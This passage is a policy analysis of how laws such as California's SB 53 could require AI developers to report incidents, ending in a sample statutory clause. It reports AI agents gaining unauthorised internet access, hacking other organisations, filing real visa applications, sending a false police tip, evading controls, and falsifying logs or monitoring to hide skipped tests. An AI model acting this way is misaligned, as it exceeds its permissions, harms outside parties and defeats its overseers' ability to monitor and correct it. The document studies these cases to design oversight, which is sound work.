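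Understanding the notices would take far more time than filing them. METR needed 11 weeks of access to Anthropic to answer one question about one company. Assessing a notice that training had become six times cheaper would be just as hard, and an official could do little of that work in two hours.

Even a notice that the government files and ignores has some value, because the company cannot later deny that it knew. But it also protects the company, which can tell a court or a legislative committee that it warned the government and the government did nothing. This objection is mostly right, and the government could address it by hiring more staff but not by defining the duty better.

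### Reports used against the developer

Developers might reasonably fear that an honest notice will be used as evidence against them. In November 2026 four groups announced a lawsuit to stop the development of advanced AI systems at five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Plaintiffs like these would want to obtain any candid warnings that developers had written.

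The existing laws offer some protection. California and New York, for example, exempt reports from public records requests. But both states allow officials to pass the reports to the Attorney General, who can sue the company.

A legislature could go further and bar anyone from using the notice as evidence of fault. The underlying facts should remain usable as evidence, because otherwise a developer could escape liability for almost anything by reporting it first. Protecting the notice alone would answer much of the objection. It would not help a company that stays silent only because the facts are bad, but a legislature has no reason to help such a company.

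Leaks are a separate risk. A regulator that held details of every leading developer's training methods and security failures would be an attractive target for hackers. The regulator could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material at each developer's offices and keeping no copy.

### Vague duties and compelled speech in US law

The US Constitution creates two further problems. Courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it requires. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak.

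Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has argued that other state AI laws compel speech and are unconstitutionally vague. In December 2025 it sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A second suit, filed in April 2026, makes both claims against Colorado's AI Act (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The Justice Department joined that challenge (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

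Neither suit challenges SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but a broad ruling on AB 2013 could threaten both laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A spokesperson for ARI, which opposes xAI's suit, told Transformer that the company's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

The most direct attack on either law seems to have come from Congress. On 19 February 2026, two Republican representatives, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, urged the Commerce Department to include the RAISE Act in its evaluation of burdensome state AI laws, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. They noted in their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, that the president had asked the department to consider whether such laws were consistent with the First Amendment. The president's order names only Colorado's law, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal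 Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that the department had missed its March deadline and still not published the evaluation.

A court hearing a compelled-speech claim would first have to choose a test. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three:

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
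|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which governments rarely manage to prove |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

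The judge in the AB 2013 case applied the intermediate test and refused to block the law, but warned that xAI might still win later. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgements.

A ruling on climate disclosure seems to support that advice. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, declined to block a California rule requiring large companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but found that a duty to publish reports on climate-related financial risk probably violated the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court objected to making companies predict uncertain events and express value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject. The panel split two to one, according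 to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), and the decision is not a final ruling on either law.

A general duty could require developers to report facts, such as "Our agents entered another company's servers on 11 July", or predictions, such as "Our internal model may soon be too capable for us to supervise". A developer could compare such a prediction with the climate-risk reports. The strongest reply is that the notice would go to a regulator in confidence, while the climate reports were for the public. Sokhansanj and Arnold's warnings likewise concern laws that make companies publish information.

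That reply is plausible, though courts could still treat a confidential report as compelled speech. In a 2025 case on drug pricing, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that tests designed for advertising are poorly suited to reports that companies write "out of legal obligation, not economic motivation". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) cited this passage in a brief supporting California against xAI. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November and mentioned their court's rulings on drug prices and climate. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

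The vagueness argument is probably weaker. US courts generally tolerate looser wording in business regulation with civil penalties than in criminal law, and requiring fault would weaken the argument further. A duty to report facts confidentially therefore has a good chance of surviving a legal challenge in the United States, but a duty to publish opinions about future catastrophe would be much harder to defend.

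### Why the duty works in finance

Principle 11 is workable for British banks largely because they talk regularly to their supervisors. After the FSA asked Prudential about Asia at a meeting in February 2010, no director who was there could sensibly have believed that the regulator would be indifferent to a huge takeover in the region. Through regular contact, firms learn something of what particular officials want to be told, instead of having to guess what a hypothetical reasonable regulator would want.

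Officials also learn what an ordinary quarter looks like at a particular bank. One who has followed it for two years may telephone to ask about a bland sentence on "enhancements to risk systems". Following banks this closely takes many staff. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups, and those banks sent the Fed internal risk reports as often as daily.

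Close contact between a supervisor and a firm does not guarantee disclosure, as Prudential's silence showed, and it can also narrow the supervisor's view. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics complained that supervisors had examined banks one at a time and neglected the risks that spread between them.

### Proposals to supervise AI developers

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes applying this approach to AI. He defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion over how to act on it. The legislature would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would start with regular reports, then ask for more documents or sit in on internal meetings when something worried them.

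At first, supervisors might only spread good safety practices between developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills expects them to discover capability gains that a developer has not made public and to see how the developer uses its own AI tools. Supervision could therefore cover the invented case, which no incident definition can do.

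*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* accepts that giving officials discretion has drawbacks. Officials may use it arbitrarily or hold back useful products, and companies may struggle to know how to comply. The paper would therefore allow supervision only where it could achieve the regulator's goal, no other approach could, and the goal matters more than these risks.

Wills believes frontier AI meets this test. The claim that no other approach would work is the hardest to accept, because nobody has tried mandatory research indicators, which would give officials much less discretion. Those indicators would have revealed the gain in the invented case, but not the messages that agents left for one another in May, which is a good reason to think that indicators alone are insufficient.

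A more demanding version would make supervision continuous and assign each developer a permanent team of supervisors. Its main justification is speed. Developers concentrate their safety tests around releases, but a model used for internal research could cause trouble between releases, and an annual inspection might come too late. A company would also find it harder to mislead a permanent team than to evade a standard form, since it can learn exactly what the form covers and word its answers to avoid disclosing problems.

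Such teams are expensive, so they make sense only where accidents could do great damage and there are few companies to supervise. Frontier AI arguably meets both conditions. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 ratio, five developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors, who could do most of their work remotely, without permanent desks at the companies. The comparison with banking is limited because researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a frontier model is safe, whereas bank supervisors have established measures of financial risk.

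### Regulatory capture

The closer supervisors get to a company, the greater the danger of regulatory capture, in which officials start to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. An official who hopes to join OpenAI for several times the salary has a reason not to annoy it. Officials who spend every week with clever, friendly engineers may also sincerely come to share their view of what counts as a problem.

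This problem is worse under supervision than under ordinary rule enforcement. If a statute requires a report within 72 hours, outsiders can see that an agency ignored a breach. But they may never know that an official decided in a confidential meeting that a worrying test result needed no action.

Regulators in other industries can reduce capture, though not eliminate it, by moving supervisors between companies every few years, making them wait before taking an industry job, or comparing how several companies handle the same risk. Rotation is awkward with so few AI developers, because a supervisor might return to the same company fairly soon, and frequent moves lose the familiarity that makes supervision useful. But an agency that depends entirely on what companies choose to tell it also has little independence from them.

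### What the three receiving bodies can do

None of the bodies that receive AI incident reports works like a bank supervisor. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois are about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Body | Getting information | Acting on it | Staff and expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A scientific panel can alert it to risks |
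| Cal OES | It receives reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to require an investigation or a follow-up | It can pass incident reports to other authorities, and only the Attorney General can sue | It is an emergency-management agency, not an AI regulator |
| New York's DIGIT | It can probably require more reports by regulation, but has no express power to compel answers | It can fine developers that lack a disclosure statement, while the Attorney General sues over missing incident reports | It announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 |

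The AI Office comes closest to what Wills describes. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. In October, the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures inadequate and asked for more, as a supervisor would. But it did so three months after the attack on Hugging Face, and its powers mostly concern models on the European market.

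DIGIT is tiny, but it belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff could learn from colleagues who do this work every day. Cal OES is the least suited to receive notices under a general duty. It knows how to coordinate a response to an emergency, but a model leading 40% of a company's research is not an emergency, and the agency would have nothing obvious to do with a notice about it.

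### A general duty without supervisors

If California amended SB 53 only to add a general duty to inform, the clearest benefit would be inside AI companies, where a compliance officer who wanted to report a worrying event could tell the chief executive that not reporting it might be illegal.

A general duty would also give employees some protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected violations. Hiding a major gain from the regulator could then be a violation, so the worried researcher in the invented case would have a much better claim to protection.

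The Attorney General could also punish a company that had plainly concealed something important. But he would usually learn of it late, from an employee or an outside victim, so the penalty would do more to deter other companies than to help with the event itself.

Early warning would improve much less. A developer unsure whether to report would have nobody to call who knew its business, and it might send a notice too general for anyone to object to. Cal OES could not make the developer explain further. The duty would probably still have produced a notice before the attack on Hugging Face, but the notice would have helped only if someone at the agency had understood it and asked OpenAI why it was about to restart the tests.

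## How to draft a duty that covers unforeseen developments

California's government has concluded that SB 53 covers too few incidents. On 18 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed an executive order asking officials to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Random Lengths News reports that the recommendations were to include a new definition of critical safety incident that covers loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. The officials published their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November.

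The Governor of California's summary of the report covers this subject only with the phrase "Expand safety incident reporting". According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report's proposals would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing "its own successor without human input".

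The recommendations are not binding, and legislators still have to turn them into a statute. LawAI has proposed detailed amendments to SB 53 to do this. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, covers both the state laws and the EU's rules.

### Which events to list whether or not harm follows

LawAI would make four kinds of event reportable as soon as they occur, even if they hurt nobody:

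- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their unauthorised modification or removal
- a model getting around its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it.

The main argument for this list is that people can observe each event. An engineer can usually tell whether an agent has left its test environment, but may not know whether the escape "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI would also keep a category for actual harm, but with a much lower threshold, so that it covers any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributes, either through one of SB 53's catastrophic dangers or through automated AI research. A biological attack that killed eight people would then clearly qualify.

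Getting around controls is the hardest of these events to define. Three federal agencies tried to in October 2026, in voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

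Hoefer's main example shows why a list should include more than cyberattacks. Anthropic told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The model had moved from a test into a live government process without breaking into anything.

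A legislature could copy the federal definition, but it would have to fix two problems. The word "significant" requires the kind of judgement that observable triggers are supposed to avoid. The word "uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do. For example, the definition would not cover a developer's internal agent that switched off its own monitoring because a hacker had hidden instructions in a document it read. A drafter can avoid both problems by listing the result, such as disabled monitoring, regardless of who caused it.

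A broad list would also produce a lot of reports. Models often try to cheat on tests, and LawAI's item on controls has no threshold for severity. The law could require an immediate report only when the model succeeds, for instance by reaching a system the developer had barred it from, and have developers count the failed attempts in their periodic reports. Officials could then see whether attempts were becoming more common without reading a notice about each one.

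Some failed attempts are too serious to report only in a quarterly count. If only a network fault stopped an agent from uploading a model's weights, the regulator should hear about it that week. GovAI recommends requiring reports of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. LawAI has argued that the EU should require reports of near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. That test is close to the wording LawAI criticises in SB 53, so near misses probably belong in the catch-all, unless the regulator can describe a kind precisely enough to list it.

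### Who may add to the list

A list of triggering events will usually be out of date if only the legislature can add to it. An ordinary California bill that passes in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, nearly 18 months after the Hugging Face attack. Legislators could act faster by passing an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds majority, or by acting in a special session, which CalMatters reports Newsom has suggested he might call.

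LawAI would let Cal OES add reporting categories by regulation. Industry can fairly object that the agency would then be deciding what companies can be fined for. But a bad category means some paperwork for companies until the agency repeals it, whereas a missing one can leave the state unaware of a serious danger. That difference justifies a fairly light procedure. California's agencies can already adopt emergency regulations, which normally lapse after 180 days unless the agency completes the full rulemaking process, including public comment. Cal OES could use the same approach for a newly discovered kind of incident.

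The statute should say that the agency "may require" further reports. New York's statute says that its office "may consider" them, so a reluctant company could argue that the office has no power to require them.

Even a fast agency will normally add a category only after it has seen or imagined an example. Regulatory updates therefore help with later incidents of a new kind, but the duty still needs a catch-all to cover the first.

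### The model or the developer

SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models, so a prosecutor may have to prove how much computation went into a model before a court considers what the model did. LawAI would instead require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, whether released, internal or still in training. Doubt about whether OpenAI's research model crossed the 10^26 threshold would no longer matter, because OpenAI itself is a frontier developer.

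This change would also keep the duty from becoming obsolete as training grows more efficient. It would extend the duty to many small models, but most of them will never do anything on the list.

LawAI's version still relies on the computing threshold to decide which companies are frontier developers. A new company with a very efficient training method might never cross that threshold, and so would not have to report anything, however dangerous its models were. The legislature could let the state designate such a company individually, much as the European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold.

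Drafters should also cover matters that do not involve any particular model. For example, a thief might steal a training method rather than a set of weights, or researchers might find a much cheaper way to train every future model. British banks must disclose "anything relating to the firm", which would cover both cases. A similar phrase for AI developers could be limited to their AI work, since the state does not need to know about matters such as a developer's office lease.

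Developers should also have to report an incident once they learn of it, whoever was running the model. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A duty limited to a developer's own tests might not cover such an incident.

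### The standard for the catch-all

A catch-all duty needs a materiality test to determine which matters are important enough to report. The test could depend on what the regulator would expect, what the developer believes, or what an investor would want to know.

British law bases the duty on what the regulator would reasonably expect to be told, which is an objective test. A prosecutor could rely on the regulator's guidance, its earlier correspondence with the company and other companies' earlier reports of similar events.

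In California most of that evidence would not exist yet. The FCA decides for itself whether a bank has broken Principle 11, and the bank can then take the case to a tribunal, whereas California's Attorney General would have to sue. A judge would then have to decide what Cal OES would reasonably expect to hear about AI research. There would be hardly any guidance on that question, so the first few judgments would be hard to predict.

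LawAI's catch-all would require a developer to report near misses and any other incident that the developer itself thinks "bears materially on public safety, public health, or national security". This answers much of the concern about fair notice, because a company knows which incidents it considers material. To prove a violation, the Attorney General would need internal messages, risk assessments or board papers showing that the company considered an incident material but did not report it.

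People within a company may hold different opinions, though. If a junior researcher is alarmed and the head of safety is not, the company will say that the head of safety speaks for it. The statute should therefore require each developer to name an officer who decides, and to record the reasons. Even then, the test excuses anyone who honestly misjudges the danger. Under it, the OpenAI leaders who, by the company's account, missed the significance of its agents' messages in early July would have had nothing to report. Prudential might have escaped a fine if it could show that it honestly thought its takeover too uncertain to matter to the FSA.

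LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to discourage wilful blindness. This would help catch events that would otherwise go unnoticed, but would help less when people notice an event without thinking about its significance. LawAI's catch-all also applies only to an "incident", and a sudden gain in research speed may not be one. LawAI covers such gains in periodic reports instead.

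Under US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court set this standard for shareholder votes in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and extended it to investment decisions in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). In *Basic*, a case about merger talks, the Court also held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. The FSA reasoned in much the same way about Prudential's takeover. Half a century of rulings makes this the most predictable of the tests, and large companies already employ lawyers who apply it every week.

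Unfortunately, investors and safety officials care about different things. An agent that spends a weekend inside a hospital's network without doing damage may not affect its developer's value. A cheaper way to train models would interest both groups, and in November Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met its threshold for faster AI research, but that disclosure was for a share sale. US securities law does not generally require companies to announce every material fact promptly. They report at fixed intervals and after listed events, and in 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading statements. Privately held companies generally don't have to file such reports.

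| | What a regulator would reasonably expect | What the developer believes material | What a reasonable investor would consider important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most useful evidence for a prosecutor | Guidance, correspondence and other companies' reports | Internal messages, risk assessments and board papers | Court rulings, analysts' testimony and the effect on the share price |
| Likely defence | The agency never indicated that it wanted this | Nobody responsible thought that it mattered | It made little difference to the company's value |
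| OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents controlled an internal service | Very likely reportable | Probably not reportable, since OpenAI resumed its tests two days later | Probably not reportable |
| A year's efficiency gain in three months | Very likely reportable | Reportable only if someone responsible saw its importance | Very likely material, but possibly not due for disclosure until the next scheduled report |

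The investor test is the least suitable of the three, although a drafter can borrow its method of weighing probability against magnitude. The other two work better together. A developer would have to report anything it believed material to public safety, and also anything that every reasonable developer with the same information would have recognised as material. The second part would prevent a company from relying on an absurd opinion. It would also leave some doubtful cases unreported, which is acceptable if the list of incident triggers already covers the common ones.

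### Periodic risk reports

SB 53 requires summaries only of the assessments a developer has made, so a developer that has made none can send nothing. LawAI's amendments would replace these summaries with quarterly risk reports, in which a large frontier developer would have to cover each category of catastrophic risk and the risks from automated AI research. It would also have to disclose any finding that a model had reached, or was likely to reach, a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk.

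LawAI does not specify which figures the reports on automated research should contain. California's November report would require one figure, the computing power that a developer uses to automate AI development. Officials would need at least that figure to enforce a cap on recursive self-improvement. But computing power is an input to the research, so if a developer's agents became twice as efficient, they could do twice the work on the same chips and the reported figure would not change. Chan and colleagues' indicators, which include the share of research contributions that AI produces, would show this gain directly.

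Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest further questions. They would ask developers:

- what proportion of their internal computation for running models goes to the models that do sensitive work, averaged over the previous month
- whether those models usually work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human direction
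- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- whether the developer has tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors.

They define an internally deployed model by what it is used for, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. This is sensible because a definition limited to unreleased models would let a developer stop reporting on its main research model as soon as it released that model.

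Charnock and colleagues would also have developers report benchmark scores every 90 days, or after a major internal update if that comes sooner. They acknowledge that the best models may soon score too highly on these benchmarks for the results to be informative. To protect trade secrets, developers would publish only high-level summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

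Between quarterly reports, LawAI would require an update within 24 hours whenever a risk "substantially exceeds the level last reported". That wording gives officials a baseline, which SB 53's deception category lacks. But a developer could avoid most updates by describing the risk vaguely in its quarterly reports. The developer would also struggle to judge within a day whether a change in research speed had substantially raised the risk, since METR needed 11 weeks to estimate the change in speed alone at Anthropic.

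A numerical trigger would be easier to apply. The developer could forecast a range for each main indicator in its quarterly report, and would have to notify the regulator if a monthly measurement fell outside that range. A developer could try to avoid notices by forecasting a very wide range, such as AI leading between 5% and 60% of its research next quarter. But the regulator would then know that the developer considered 60% possible, and could ask why.

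### Deadlines

California's November report recommends that developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, a day less than New York and Illinois allow. Hoefer reports that the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires such reports.

A 48-hour deadline is reasonable for reporting an observable event if the first notice can be short and incomplete. OpenAI's handling of the breach of the Australian Medicare portal is a good argument for early notice. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing the Australian government at a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before its investigation ended.

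The developer should then have to complete and correct its first notice as it learns more. SB 53 makes this optional. The catch-all duty needs a slightly longer deadline than the listed incidents, perhaps five days, because someone has to decide whether the matter is material.

A reporting deadline has no effect until the company notices the event. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a 48-hour deadline starting at discovery would have saved a few days at most. A duty to look for incidents would have shortened the delay more than a tighter deadline.

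### Protection for those who report

A developer has reason to fear that its own report will be used against it. CalMatters notes that in the week California released its recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Bonta's office can receive incident reports from Cal OES.

GovAI recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements that give a company some protection from penalties if it reports early and candidly. LawAI raises the same idea for the EU and points to aviation. In the United States, pilots who report their own mistakes to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, provided that the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident. The arrangement works partly because each pilot has little to gain from abusing it, but a large AI company could run risky tests and rely on prompt reports to avoid penalties.

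Protecting only the notice, and not the conduct it reports, seems safer for AI developers. The law could also waive penalties for minor reporting mistakes that developers correct.

Employees who report dangers also need protection. The November report would extend California's whistleblower rules to contractors and former employees, who include many professional model testers. A catch-all would help further if the rules protected anyone who reasonably believed that the developer owed a notice, because employees would no longer have to judge whether a danger could kill more than 50 people. Cal OES should also be on the list of bodies to which employees can safely report, since it would receive the developer's own account.

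### Power to investigate

A regulator that receives a vague notice needs a way to find out more. LawAI's proposal would let Cal OES demand records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the developer's systems with outside experts, and publish the findings. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan how to fix what went wrong, and someone would check that they did. GovAI also proposes more reliable "agent attribution", meaning ways to identify whose agent did something. This would have been useful to Ruby Central, which deleted hundreds of malicious packages months before researchers publicly linked them to OpenAI.

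The choice of investigator also matters. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to please AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters. The November report suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies. Auditors would have to give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would then have information that did not depend on what the developer considered material.

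Under the same report's proposal, Cal OES would investigate after each emergency shutdown order. Such an order comes too late to be the only trigger. Investigating the access that OpenAI's agents gained in May might have been dull, inexpensive and far more useful than an investigation after July's attack.

LawAI would also let Cal OES send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness. Companies would then have a reason to value the system, because they would receive warnings as well as send them.

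### A sample clause

The following clause combines these choices. "The Office" means whichever agency receives the reports. A separate section would give it the investigative powers that LawAI proposes.

> **1.** A frontier developer must notify the Office within 48 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that any of the following has happened, whether or not it caused harm:
>
> (a) someone has accessed, altered or copied unreleased model weights without authorisation;
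>
> (b) one of its models has reached a system the developer had barred it from, or has disabled or falsified its monitoring, outside an exercise designed to produce that behaviour;
>
> (c) one of its models has entered or disrupted another organisation's computer system without permission while the developer or an outside evaluator was training, testing or using the model; or
>
> (d) an event that the Office has listed by regulation.
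>
> **2.** A frontier developer must notify the Office within five days of learning of any other event, discovery or plan relating to its AI work if it believes that the matter bears materially on public safety, public health or national security, or if every reasonable developer with the same information would believe so.
>
> **3.** Every three months, a large frontier developer must report the share of its research that AI leads, the pace of its gains in training efficiency, and the number of failed attempts by its models to evade controls. It must measure the first two monthly using the Office's method, forecast a range for each, and notify the Office within 24 hours of a result outside that range.
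>
> **4.** A frontier developer must maintain reasonable procedures for detecting these matters, name an officer to decide what paragraph 2 requires, and complete or correct its notices as it learns more.
>
> **5.** No one may use a notice given in good faith as evidence of the developer's fault. This does not protect the underlying facts.

The next table applies the clause to cases from earlier sections, as if it had been in force at the time.

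| Case | Paragraph | When the developer would have had to report |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent tries and fails to reach the internet on 8 May | 3 | In the next quarterly count |
| OpenAI's agents gain unauthorised internet access on 26 May | 1(b) | About 28 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents flood RubyGems | 1(c) | Two days after OpenAI had reason to connect the packages to its agents |
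| OpenAI's agents enter the Australian portal | 1(c) | Two days after OpenAI discovered it |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | 1(c) | Two days after Anthropic found each breach |
| A company finds on 3 March that someone has copied its weights | 1(a) | 5 March, instead of 16 July under SB 53 |
| AI's share of research rises from 5% to 40% in the invented case | 3 | 1 March, if the developer had forecast no more than 20% and the share rose steadily after January |

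Paragraphs 1 and 3 cover all of these cases without the catch-all in paragraph 2, partly because the drafter of this clause already knew about them. The catch-all would matter if, for example, a developer discovered a training method that needed a sixth of the usual computation, but had not yet used it and its monthly figures had not changed. It might also be needed for the visa applications, because a developer could argue that a public web form is not a system from which it had barred the model.

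The clause would require some reports that nobody needs. If a model falsified its logs to hide that it had skipped a few software tests, paragraph 1(b) would still require the developer to report it within 48 hours. The Office could exempt such cases once it had seen enough of them to describe them safely. Until then, a short notice would take the developer perhaps an hour. Repeated notices from the same company may also lead an official to question its monitoring.
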